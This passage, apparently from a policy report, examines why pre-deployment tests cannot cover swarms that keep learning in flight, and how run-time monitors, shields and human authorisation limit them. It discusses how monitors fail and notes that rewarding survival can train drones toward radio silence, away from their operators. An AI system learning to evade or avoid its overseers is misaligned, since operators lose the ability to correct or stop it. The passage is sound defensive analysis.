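A small game illustrates what might happen when both sides learn. A swarm chooses between a northern and a southern route, and an opponent chooses which one to jam. If both choose each route half the time, neither can do better by changing. Suppose the swarm starts by going north 60% of the time, while the opponent starts by jamming north 50% of the time. In each round, the opponent shifts towards the swarm's favoured route by half the swarm's distance from 50%, and the swarm shifts away from the opponent's favoured route by half the opponent's distance from 50%.

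After five rounds, the swarm goes north only 38% of the time, and the opponent jams north 63% of the time. The opponent then follows the swarm south, and the cycle continues. Under this rule the swings grow by about 12% a round, until one side reaches a limit and always chooses the same route. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. This happens even though each side responds correctly to what the other just did. Other learning rules, such as averaging over many past rounds, can settle down in games of this type.

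Learning would also make an opponent's tactics harder to identify. Walton and colleagues cite research by Peltier and colleagues in which a neural network watches an attacking swarm move and identifies which of four tactics it is using. In later work, the defenders moved in ways planned to provoke more revealing reactions. This makes sense against attackers that always react in the same way, but an attacker that learns would also learn from the provocation, and might change tactics before the defenders identified the first one.

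The same review covers simulations and quadrotor experiments in which defenders herd a risk-averse swarm away from a protected area. The method relies on the attackers' tendency to avoid danger, so a swarm that had learned strong avoidance from its losses might be easier to herd. One that had learned to ignore the herding would probably suffer more losses. The outcome would depend on both sides' learning rules and on the order of events, and a tester normally has access to only one side's rules.

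## Why tests before deployment do not cover later learning

Testers who examine a learning swarm before deployment need to assess both the policy that the drones carry at take-off and the learning process that can change it afterwards. If the policy were fixed, every trial would add evidence about the software that will fly. But the learning process can turn it into many other policies, most of which don't exist when the tests take place.

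### One approved policy and its successors

The learning process is a rule, *U*, that combines the current weights with the latest event to produce new weights:

*w*₁ = *U*(*w*₀, *e*₁), then *w*₂ = *U*(*w*₁, *e*₂), and so on

Here *w*₀ is the approved weights and *e*₁ is the first event, such as a loss or a safe return. Trials with *w*₀ are good evidence about *w*₀ but much weaker evidence about *w*₈, which also depends on *U* and on eight events that nobody has seen yet.

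With its approved weight of 0.40, the toy policy would fly on at an interference reading of 0.8 in all 3,000 test flights, but a single loss raised the weight to 0.55 and made the next drone turn back. The test results are still accurate for the approved policy, but the swarm no longer uses that policy.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but testers would have to find it, decide whether it was a sensible response to the branches, and work out how it affected the vehicle on other brown ground. The department concludes that test results for systems that learn provide "only a snapshot" of performance.

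Testers can also examine *U* by putting the swarm through many sequences of events and looking at the policies that result. Good results would show that learning usually helps, but not that every policy it produces is acceptable. Even the same sequence can lead to different policies, because many learning methods involve chance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled systems in realistic conditions, tells testers to allow for the fact that repeated training on the same data can produce different models.

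### How many trials a claim needs

If a policy fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a military needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of 2,995 trials without a failure would be 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, or 5%. If one trial fails, the military needs about 4,700 trials in total. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

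The trials must be independent, which is hard to achieve. If testers fly 100 times at each of 30 places, and the place alone determines whether the policy fails, they have 30 independent trials rather than 3,000. Thirty trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

These numbers apply to one policy. If the swarm meets one of five kinds of event at each of eight successive points in a mission, it can have 5⁸, or 390,625, possible histories. The events might be a safe return, a loss, jamming, a restored link and a false alarm. Each history may leave the swarm with different weights, and testing every result to the same standard would take 390,625 × 2,995 runs, or about 1.2 billion. At ten minutes per flight, that is more than 22,000 years of flying.

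Testers can sometimes sample histories instead of examining each one separately. They could draw 3,000 at random, let the swarm learn from each, and test each resulting policy once. If none failed, they could claim with 95% confidence that the average failure rate across histories was below 1 in 1,000. This would be evidence about the learning process, and it would take little more effort than testing one fixed policy.

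But an average can hide a dangerous history. If a history that occurs once in 2,000 missions always taught the swarm something that made it fail, a random sample of 3,000 missions would have a 22% chance of missing it. The swarm could still meet the target, because this history adds only 1 in 2,000 to the average failure rate. Once the swarm had learned the wrong lesson, it would probably repeat the mistake in every similar encounter until somebody corrected it.

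Five events and eight points are also a small example. With ten kinds of event at 20 points there are 10²⁰ histories, and a computer completing a million runs a second would need over nine billion years to test them all to this standard. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and teammates among the conditions that can vary for an autonomous system, and estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions to trillions. Regan and Davidovic (2023) call the range of scenarios to test "immense, if not infinite" in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a paper on the ethics of developing such weapons.

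### Shortcuts and their assumptions

Engineers can reduce the number of runs by grouping histories that should have the same effect. If only the number of each kind of event mattered, and not the order, the 390,625 histories would fall into 495 groups. Testing one history from each group would take about 1.5 million runs, which is feasible in simulation.

For many learning rules, though, the order of outcomes matters. The earlier rule for estimating danger starts at 0.05, moves 30% of the way towards each outcome, and makes the swarm avoid an area once the estimate passes 0.5. A loss, a safe return and another loss bring the estimate to 0.46, so the drones keep visiting the area. A safe return followed by two losses brings it to 0.53, so they stop. Testers who put both histories in one group would examine only one of these behaviours.

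In combinatorial testing, testers choose a set of test runs that covers every combination of any few factors, assuming that most failures require only a few factors to coincide. The eight-point example has 700 possible pairs of events at two different points, and a few dozen well-chosen histories can cover all of them. The method could miss a failure that requires a longer sequence of events, such as the seven losses in a row before a slower learner abandons a dangerous area.

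Another approach is to search for failures deliberately. Software starts with an ordinary history, changes one event, keeps the change if it brings the swarm closer to a mistake, and repeats. This can find a failure in a few hundred runs that random testing would miss in many thousands. But if the search finds no failure in 3,000 runs, that result does not establish a failure rate, because the 95% calculation requires runs drawn at random from the conditions of use. It shows only that this search method found no failure when starting from these histories.

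Formal methods use mathematical proof in place of some trials. Suppose engineers restrict the toy policy's weight to values between 0.35 and 0.45. At an interference reading of 0.8, the product of weight and reading then lies between 0.28 and 0.36, below the limit of 0.40. This proves, without any trials, that the drone flies on after every possible history. The proof covers all readings below about 0.89. Between about 0.89 and 1.14, the decision still depends on what the drone has learned.

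The restriction also removes much of the reason for learning. The swarm could no longer raise the weight to 0.55 after a loss, so it could never learn to turn back at a reading of 0.8, even if such readings did mean danger. A proof also covers only the mathematical model, which does not include a faulty sensor that reports 0.8 when the interference is much stronger. For a network with thousands of weights, engineers can often prove simple properties, such as a limit on speed, but they have no agreed mathematical definition of "attacks only lawful targets" to prove. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) presents formal methods as a complement to physical testing.

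### When a simulator is wrong about the next lesson

Simulation lets testers do very large numbers of runs and destroy simulated drones without paying for real ones. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, regards it as unavoidable. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that live tests across all combat scenarios are "simply not feasible" and that testers must keep checking simulations against results from physical tests.

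The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems notes that some decision software runs properly only in real time, so speeding up a simulation may make it less realistic and less useful. If each of the 1.2 billion runs took the full ten minutes, 10,000 simulators working day and night would need more than two years, and by then the engineers would probably have replaced the software.

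The same guidebook describes a "reality gap", which appears when a simulator leaves out uncertainties or interactions that matter in the real world. A simulator that understates radio reflections, for example, may misrepresent how a drone with a fixed policy acts. When the policy is still learning, the error also affects what the drone learns, and therefore the policy it uses in the next event. If the simulator made each update to the toy policy's weight 0.02 too small, the weight could be wrong by 0.16 after eight updates, which is more than the 0.15 change that reversed the drone's decision.

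Engineers can compare simulated and real flights and correct the simulator. This works best for events that happen often on a test range, such as gusts or weak signals. Real data on how an enemy destroys a drone are much scarcer. Regan and Davidovic argue that, when the risks of deploying a weapon are especially high, testers should prefer data from actual conditions to simulated data. For a swarm that learns from its losses, testers could not fully follow that advice until the swarm had lost drones to an enemy.

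### Conditions that change, and an enemy who changes them

A failure rate measured in a test applies only to the mixture of conditions in that test. In an invented example, a fixed recognition policy fails once in 10,000 flights in clear weather and once in 50 in snow. If 1% of the test flights take place in snow, the overall rate is about 1 in 3,300, below the target of 1 in 1,000. In a winter campaign with snow on half the flights, the same unchanged policy fails about once in 100, so the old test result is misleading.

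Learning in the field could correct this if there are enough failures in snow to learn from and the labels are reliable. The Department of Defense also sees a risk in not using such learning, because an enemy may be able to exploit a system that always reacts in the same way. Its guidebook says that trustworthy learning systems could have significant advantages when the battlefield changes quickly.

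The improvement may also bring catastrophic forgetting, which the department warns can affect rare but highly important situations that don't come up in everyday use. A swarm that spends a month over open fields may see thousands of vehicles but no ambulance or surrendering crew. Its average score could rise that month even as it got worse at handling the cases that matter most for civilians.

An intelligent opponent creates a different statistical problem because, unlike snow, it looks for the policy's weaknesses. If a fixed policy fails in one condition out of 2,000, random trials will put its failure rate at about 0.05%. An opponent who discovers that condition can try to produce it every time, and the failure rate in battle could then approach 100%. Testers of fixed policies face this problem too, so they have experts play the enemy.

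An opponent influences what a learning swarm learns as well as what it encounters. A dangerous history that would occur by chance once in 2,000 missions could become common if the enemy benefited from causing it, so testers can't rely on its being rare. The average across randomly drawn histories therefore loses most of its value. It becomes more important to test each history separately, or to prove a limit that holds for all of them, but this is also the situation with the most histories to cover.

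### Small tests and large swarms

Testing a swarm is also harder than testing the same number of separate drones. A flight by 100 interacting drones counts as roughly one trial of the swarm's behaviour, because one cause can affect all of them. At five flights a day, 3,000 live trials of the full swarm would take 600 days. Testers will therefore probably fly a few drones and use simulation for the rest. The Department of Defense recommends simulation for studying swarms partly because a simulation can represent many systems at once.

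Some behaviour cannot appear in a small test. A test with eight drones would not show how steeply the spread of silence can rise in a large swarm, and a test with one learning drone would miss the swings on a shared radio channel when eight learn at once. Passing a test at one swarm size is therefore weak evidence of how a swarm of another size will behave, unless engineers understand how interactions between drones change with their number.

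Losses increase the number of possible teams that need testing, and separate learning increases it further. Eight identical drones with one fixed policy need testing at only eight team sizes, from one drone to eight. At 3,000 trials for each size, that is 24,000 runs. If the drones have learned separately and now behave differently, it also matters which ones survive. There are then 255 possible teams, and testing each one 3,000 times would take 765,000 runs. With 50 drones, the number of possible teams rises from 50 if the drones are identical to more than a million billion if they all behave differently.

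Most published results for changing team sizes, such as the simulations by Lin and colleagues and by Lamenza and colleagues, come from policies that do not learn during use. Neither study showed whether a policy that had kept learning in a full swarm would still work when only a few drones remained.

### What official testers advise

Official testers acknowledge most of these limits. By 2016, scientific advisers to the Pentagon were arguing that systems that learn would require a significant change from static test practices. In evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), Charles Ovink of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs said it was unclear whether anyone had a proven method for testing systems that may respond differently to the same test. He added that changes in the data or the algorithms after deployment could alter behaviour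 further. The US Department of Defense similarly says in its 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that it is difficult to generalise from particular tests.

Current American test procedures do not fully cover swarms that learn. The December 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, as recognition models do. It expressly excludes reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, until test procedures for it mature. On a plain reading, this exclusion covers a swarm policy trained that way even if its weights never change in use. Yet the manual also requires testers to describe emergent behaviour as a system "learns and changes its behavior". Test plans must specify when, how and how often models train, including whether they train during the tests.

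The guidebook on AI-enabled systems likewise leaves a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to later editions. The guidebook on autonomous systems, published seven months later, discusses online learning, which it calls "dynamic learning" and describes as not yet widespread. It suggests methods such as assurance cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptable, with evidence for each step), adversarial testing, run-time monitors and continued testing after the military accepts a system. It does not specify how many trials would be enough for a system that keeps learning.

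The most common official answer is to keep testing after deployment. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon on science and technology, recommended continuous testing through training and operations. This suits retraining at a ground node much better than learning in flight. If testing one version requires 3,000 simulated runs, at one second per run, the test takes 50 minutes. A drone that updates its weights 50 times a second would make 150,000 further updates in that time. If the drone has lost its link, it can't send the new weights to the testers.

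Continuous testing also needs enough qualified staff. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the Pentagon's operational test office lost nearly 100 civilian posts in 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Some of the remaining staff had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields where they lacked expertise. The test office plans to overhaul its policies and manuals, so the exclusion of reinforcement learning may not last, but the office would still need enough qualified staff to carry out any new procedures.

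### Measuring before and after

The most direct evidence would come from testing the same swarm before and after it learns in use. Testers would keep a frozen copy of the approved policy, let another copy learn during a mission, and run both through the same cases. The cases should include the conditions the swarm met on that mission, the conditions from its original tests, and rare situations in which a mistake would be serious.

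A higher total score can hide new failures. Suppose the approved policy handles 950 of 1,000 cases correctly and the later one handles 960. The later policy may have kept all the old successes and added ten, or it may have gained 40 and lost 30, and those 30 could all involve civilians. Engineers call the search for lost successes regression testing, and the Department of Defense notes that online learning is harder to manage when testers can't easily do it.

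The governments and companies behind the military trials described earlier published no such comparison. Civil researchers have made some measurements. Ren and colleagues, for example, found that their quadrotor's top speed rose as it learned. However, the learning was meant to improve speed, and the result does not show whether other skills became worse. The test also involved only one drone and no opponent.

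### The comparison with human troops

Supporters of learning weapons can reply that this standard is unreasonable, because armies never test a platoon on 390,625 histories before sending it into battle. Soldiers also change in combat as they learn from losses, become tired or frightened, and invent tactics that nobody approved in training. If a swarm makes fewer mistakes than the troops it replaces, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths.

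Exhaustive testing cannot be the requirement. Military operators also adapt equipment in useful ways that its designers did not foresee. For example, the Department of Defense describes how operators developed techniques for using the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, against moving vehicles. A ban on all changes after approval would have prevented this. The department also suggests using human performance as a baseline where a relevant standard exists, and Regan and Davidovic argue that testers should compare an AI-enabled weapon with the available alternatives, including people.

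Using human performance as the baseline can reduce the number of trials needed. If trained crews misidentify one vehicle in 200, testers need about 600 trials without a misidentification to show with 95% confidence that a policy does better, compared with 3,000 for a rate of 1 in 1,000. But each policy needs its own 600 trials, so testing the policies that result from all 390,625 histories would still take about 234 million runs.

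People also start with much in common. An examiner who sees a soldier treat a wounded prisoner properly can infer something about how the soldier would treat another prisoner in different weather, because people usually understand what the rule is for. The inference sometimes fails, but armies have long experience of how. A network can learn to avoid fallen branches by avoiding everything brown, which a human driver would be very unlikely to do. Good performance in one case is therefore weaker evidence about the next case for a network than for a person.

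Another difference between soldiers and drones is that the same update can be copied to every drone. If each of 100 soldiers has a 1% chance of drawing a dangerous lesson from an event, one of them will do so on average, and the others may notice. The average is the same for 100 drones that receive a single update with a 1% chance of being dangerous, but either all of the drones learn the dangerous lesson or none do. Bad habits can spread through a human unit too, though usually more slowly than an update spreads through a swarm.

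Engineers can copy a machine's policy exactly, run the copy through thousands of cases overnight and restore an earlier version if it fails, none of which is possible with a soldier. These advantages are greatest when the policy remains unchanged long enough to test, so they are a much stronger argument for retraining between missions than for learning in flight.

Armies manage changes in people partly by giving them responsibility in stages. The Department of Defense proposes certifying autonomous systems in a similar way, for a few tasks first and more later. Regan and Davidovic cite a comparison with medical residents, who gradually take on riskier work without supervision. This works for residents because skill and judgement usually carry over from one month to the next. When a swarm changes its own weights, part of its good record comes from earlier versions, so testers would need evidence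 that the current version still has the abilities that justified giving it more tasks. Residents also work near senior doctors who can step in, whereas a swarm that has lost its communications link has no such supervisor and may be learning fastest at that point.

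## Limits and human control during the mission

Engineers can restrict what a swarm's learned policies can do, even though testers cannot examine every policy the swarm might learn. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a run-time layer that limits a learned controller's authority without trying to make the controller fully verifiable. If a separate mechanism keeps a drone inside a boundary whatever the controller's weights are, testers can examine that mechanism once. Which of the 390,625 possible learning histories occurred then has no effect on whether the drone stays inside the boundary, but it can still affect any behavior the mechanism doesn't check.

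### The learner proposes and the monitor checks

A run-time monitor checks each action the learned policy proposes, such as a speed and a direction, before it reaches the drone's motors or weapon. The monitor calculates where the action could take the drone before the next check, and whether a simple, well-tested fallback could still bring it back to safety from there. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over, perhaps by turning the drone round, and the policy regains control only when the drone is well clear of the limit.

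In an invented example, a drone must not cross the edge of its search area. It flies at 20 metres a second and needs 30 metres to turn round, and its position estimate may be off by up to 10 metres. If the monitor checks once a second, it has to act when the estimated distance to the edge is less than 60 metres, which allows 20 metres for flight before the next check, 30 for the turn and 10 for the position error. This calculation doesn't use the policy's weights, so learning cannot invalidate it.

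Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a system of AI agents for critical operations, credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) says the architecture was originally meant to let engineers try out complicated new controllers, or update a controller in a running system, without endangering the equipment.

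Nesti and colleagues built a version for a small wheeled rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The monitor received distances from a laser scanner ten times a second. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and then stopped it. A person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop came within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave towards the walls, but the monitor slowed it and it reached the end of the corridor.

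The network and the monitor ran in isolated parts of the same computer. A learning drone would need the same separation, because a monitor offers little protection if a learning update can change it.

This protection restricts the learned controller to conditions from which engineers have certified that the fallback can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out this restriction in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, though they also found that a Simplex design for mobile robots stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. If engineers have shown that a fallback works at up to 10 metres a second, a policy that could fly safely at 15 cannot exceed 10.

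Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed computing a shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice when it is unsafe. In both cases, it blocks any action that would make a later violation of the rule unavoidable, so a vehicle approaching a cliff has to brake while it can still stop. This protection holds while the policy is still learning, even if it learns badly.

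A shield's guarantee also depends on the simplified model including everything that could happen. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated agent in a small grid world that learned to reach its goal while persistently avoiding an adversary. The shield could plan for the worst case because the adversary had only a few possible moves. A real enemy has many more, and a shield gives no guarantee against a move its designers left out.

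Putting a monitor on each drone leaves further gaps in a swarm. Each monitor checks only its own drone's actions, so the monitors may approve 50 separate decisions to stop transmitting that together silence the whole swarm. Identical monitors can also fail together, as identical drones can. *GURU* describes how the nuclear industry guards against shared software faults by using differently designed systems. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception, likewise favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

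### What a monitor can measure

A time limit is the easiest limit to check. If a mission is limited to 40 minutes, a simple timer can end it then, whatever the swarm has learned and whether or not it has a communications link to its operators.

Position is harder, because jamming can affect satellite navigation as well as communication. Suppose the drone in the boundary example loses its satellite signal and its position estimate drifts by a metre every second. After five minutes, the possible error has grown by 300 metres, which increases the safety margin from 60 metres to 360. In a search area 700 metres wide, no point is that far from both edges, so the monitor has to end the search. But the monitor can detect the problem, because engineers can estimate how quickly the error grows.

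No sensor directly measures whether a person is a civilian. A monitor that checks this needs its own recognition model, which is the same kind of component it is supposed to supervise. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, illustrates the problem with a household robot that picks up the wrong cup. A monitor that checks sensors and hardware may raise no alarm, because every part is working normally.

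*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) used a simulated car to test a monitor that checks a pedestrian detector against a rule, without understanding the scene. The rule was that any pedestrian within 30 metres must remain detected, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of camera frames. Rain, glare, fog and obstacles caused the detector to break the rule in 31 of 100 difficult runs, without any error message. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a person it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

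In the two runs that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The label was steady and its confidence was high, so the monitor had no sign of an error. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. Software can enforce that rule in a simulator, which records what each object really is. A monitor in a real car lacks that information, as does a monitor on an armed drone that has confidently labelled a farmer as a soldier.

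A second recognition model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two models each miss 5% of civilians and their errors are independent, both will miss the same civilian in 1 of 400 cases. If they learned from the same footage and fail on the same people, both will miss 1 in 20. Even two excellent models may not be enough to determine a person's legal status, because a soldier who is surrendering can look much like one who is fighting.

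This weakness makes a monitor more useful for limiting how much harm a swarm can do than for judging whether a particular attack is lawful. For target selection, engineers would have to restrict the learning itself or keep a person involved in the decision.

### Restricting what the swarm may learn

One proposal is to freeze everything involved in selecting and attacking targets, and let the swarm learn only how to navigate. A swarm that loses drones could then find safer routes but could not lower its own threshold for using force. But it also could not learn to recognise a new decoy or a newly marked ambulance until it returned to base.

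Targeting can still change during a mission when the targeting weights are frozen. Suppose a fixed recognition model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in 1% of cases at 100 metres and 5% at 400 metres. If the navigation policy learns from losses to stay 400 metres away instead of 100, the error rate rises fivefold. Targeting also changes if a frozen formula for ranking targets uses a danger estimate that the swarm updates in flight. Engineers would therefore have to keep values learned during the mission out of the targeting software and set fixed limits on the conditions in which it may be used, such as a maximum distance.

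Bychkov's theoretical design for rescue drones gives the learned policy no software connection to safety actions. The drone's program evaluates its safety instructions first in every cycle, and reviewers can confirm this order by inspecting the program. However, Bychkov leaves checking compliance with rules of engagement (a military's instructions on when to use force) to future work.

Other limits apply to the mission as a whole. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a draft for international negotiations from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, lists restrictions on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks. The last three suit a run-time monitor because they are measurable. They limit the damage a badly trained swarm can do, but the swarm may have to stop while lawful targets remain. They do not prevent a wrong attack within the permitted area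 and time.

A limit on the number of attacks is also hard to enforce when the swarm splits. Suppose eight drones may make three attacks between them. If a ridge divides them into two groups and each group counts only its own attacks, they could make six. Engineers can avoid this by assigning one attack each to three specific drones before take-off. The total then can't exceed three, but if one of those drones crashes before attacking, its attack is lost.

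Engineers can also test updates before the swarm uses them. In shadow mode, a new version receives the same sensor readings as the current one, but only the current version controls the drone. If the two disagree on 20 decisions out of 10,000, a reviewer can concentrate on those 20. This catches mistakes in individual decisions, but it requires extra computing and adds a delay. It is less effective at revealing the consequences of those decisions. If the new version would have turned back at a ridge but the current version flies on, engineers never see what would have happened after turning back.

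A simulation can fill part of that gap. Bychkov proposes that the top level of his swarm test each new strategy in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the swarm that runs up to 1,000 times faster than real time. With his typical values, testing takes 2.5 seconds (five steps of half a second) and distribution takes two, for a total of 4.5 seconds within a limit of ten. At full speed, 2.5 seconds of testing covers only about 42 minutes of simulated flight. Simulating 3,000 ten-minute flights would take half an hour of real time.

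Bychkov acknowledges that the simulation reduces the risk of poor strategies but does not formally guarantee safety. The simulation is also unavailable when it is most needed, because the top level stops once the groups lose contact, while the individual drones keep learning.

If a bad update gets through, the swarm can return to an earlier version, although this cannot undo an attack it has already carried out. The software that isolates the rover's neural network can shut down a compromised part of the system and restore a trusted backup from outside. Storing an old set of weights is easy, but something has to detect that the new set is worse before the old one is restored. Restoring it also discards anything useful the drones have learned since, so they may again fly a route on which other drones were lost. The drones have to restore stored maps and memory along with the weights, and any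 drone out of contact will continue with the newer version unless it can detect the fault itself.

The strictest option is to allow learning only between missions. This prevents the swarm from using untested weights in flight and gives people time to compare versions. However, a swarm that meets a new form of jamming must finish the mission with an outdated policy, and may lose drones that onboard learning would have saved. Even with fixed weights, a policy with memory can surprise its operators. The option also protects civilians only if the tests between missions are thorough. It still has the strongest case of these options for weapons, because the benefits of learning in flight remain largely theoretical and the approval problem is immediate.

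### Thirty interruptions an hour

Monitors create work for the people who supervise the swarm. A monitor that checks each of 50 drones once a minute makes 3,000 checks an hour. If 1% of those checks produce a false alarm, the operator gets 30 interruptions an hour, or one every two minutes. If each takes three minutes to investigate, an hour of flight creates 90 minutes of work.

If three real problems also occur in that hour and the monitor catches them all, the operator still receives ten false alarms for each real one. This creates a strong incentive to dismiss alarms without looking closely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assessing robots, lists alert overload, out-of-date information and badly chosen thresholds among the ways monitoring can fail.

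Military users want fewer people per drone, which makes the problem worse. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it. In a reported combat use by the Ukrainian company Swarmer, one operator controlled a scout and two bombers, and the company says it has tested swarms of up to 25. The same monitor would raise about two false alarms an hour with three drones and 15 an hour with 25.

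Letting the drones respond to alarms automatically saves the operator's time but can cost the swarm many of its drones during the mission. If every alarm sends a drone home, each drone has only a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of completing the hour without a false alarm. On average, false alarms would send home about 23 of the 50.

Even a much better monitor can do more harm than good, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found in *RESCUE*, a study of simulated robot arms. They saved the state of the simulation at many moments, then returned to each one to compare letting the robot continue with trying a scripted recovery. They separately calculated the harm from stopping and restarting the task. Under their assumptions about that harm, even a detector that caught every failure could interrupt only 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts before the needless restarts outweighed its benefit. A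 false-alarm rate of 1% per check would interrupt 45% of flights over 60 checks.

The value of an alarm also depended on the fallback. Of 66 failed attempts in one set, 14 contained a moment from which continuing would probably have succeeded. The number rose to 34 when the robot could either continue or use the scripted recovery. In other conditions, the recovery made results worse. These robots could lose only time, so the limit of 2.0–3.3% does not apply to weapons. If a commander considers a wrongful attack 99 times as bad as a needlessly cancelled one, then under the earlier threshold formula the commander should cancel whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1%. Many false alarms would then be acceptable for attacks, but not for ordinary flying.

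Requiring two alarms in a row would cut interruptions from 30 an hour to about 0.3 if the errors were independent. But snow on a camera can cause the same error at every check, and waiting a minute for confirmation lets a drone at 20 metres a second fly another 1.2 kilometres. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) instead limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run. With a limit of 5% per flight, 50 drones would produce at most 2.5 false alarms on average. The trade-off is that a monitor that waits for stronger evidence may detect a real problem later.

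The monitor could also keep learning after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested such monitors on robots. When comparing a failed run with a successful one, the learning monitor rated the failed run as riskier 85.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a frozen monitor. It improved only as the results of new runs arrived, and those results are often missing when a swarm loses drones for unknown reasons. Reviewers would also have to approve a second changing system. For a limit on the use of force, a fixed monitor is probably easier to justify, even if it raises more false alarms.

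### Control without a link

When the link fails, the operator can no longer respond to alarms or stop an attack. Any remaining human control has to come from decisions people made earlier and the drone's default behavior.

The value of a decision made in advance depends on how specific it is and how quickly the drone acts on it. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration by Auterion on a farm in Maryland. An operator marked five points on the image of a tank and pressed one button. Five drones carrying chalk in place of explosives then flew the last 200 metres on their own. The operator had chosen the tank, and at an assumed speed of 20 metres a second the drones would reach it in ten seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second could move 14 metres in that time.

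The Swedish drone that selected its own target in January had much broader authority. It searched for about 200 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 280 metres. Amir reported that the drone stayed connected throughout, so the demonstration did not test what the weapon would do without a connection.

In other systems, a person has to act again before an attack. The Straits Times describes Pasika, a Ukrainian system whose drones fly to an area and circle until an operator tells them to strike. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said that a person must currently confirm any target chosen by AI, but that a system without that step was technically possible (RTVI's *Bloomberg*, a Russian-language summary of the same Bloomberg report). These drones should not attack if the link fails before the instruction or confirmation arrives.

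Designers can choose whether a drone that loses its link to the operator keeps its permission to attack. If the authorisation lasts until somebody cancels it, the drone keeps that permission. If the authorisation expires after, say, two minutes unless the operator renews it, the drone loses permission when the time runs out. The second arrangement preserves more human control, but the main military objection to it is that an enemy can stop every attack by jamming the link for two minutes.

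What a drone does after losing its link also matters. Hellander told TechRadar that disconnection should be "a designed operating state with explicit limits", but each of the usual responses has a drawback. Holding position uses up the battery, landing may leave the drone in enemy hands, and 50 drones returning at once may get in each other's way. A designer could combine them, for example by forbidding new attacks after 30 seconds without a link and sending the drone home after five minutes. The drone must time these steps itself, because it can't receive commands while disconnected.

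People disagree most about whether a disconnected drone may still use force. Supporters argue that a weapon that stops when jammed is of little use in a war where jamming is common. They can also cite Israel's Harpy as a precedent. Amir notes that the Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. IBTimes UK describes the Chinese HG-STR method, so far tested only in simulation, as a way for drones to keep finding and destroying targets when jamming cuts their links.

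Opponents reply that the situation may change after the last contact, when nobody can call the weapon back. Hellander himself called targeting from a partial or out-of-date picture risky. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected to negotiators deleting a requirement that the effects of such weapons be adequately predictable to the people responsible for them.

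The two sides are often discussing different cases. If a drone is on a ten-second flight to a tank that a person has just selected, circumstances have little time to change, and breaking off could send the armed drone somewhere nobody chose. A drone that starts a new search 20 minutes after losing contact relies almost entirely on its software to select targets. The Harpy is also a limited precedent, because it homes in on radar signals, which are much easier to recognise than combatants.

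Online learning weakens the case for letting an armed drone continue its mission after it loses contact with its operator, because the person who gave permission did so for an earlier version of the policy. A rescue drone that keeps adapting while disconnected poses limited risk to others, but an armed drone could kill people through behaviour that nobody has reviewed. Designers could freeze the armed drone's weights when the link fails, or lock its weapon until a person has examined what it learned. They would also need to watch for training that discourages contact with the operator, since rewarding survival can favour radio silence.

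## Certification and legal review of a weapon that changes

Aviation regulators and weapons lawyers both have to decide whether an approval still holds after the software changes. Regulators assess whether an aircraft system is safe enough, while weapons lawyers also assess whether armed forces can use the weapon lawfully. Both have workable procedures for software that people retrain and retest between flights, but they have much less to offer for software that changes during a flight.

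### How civil regulators approve changing software

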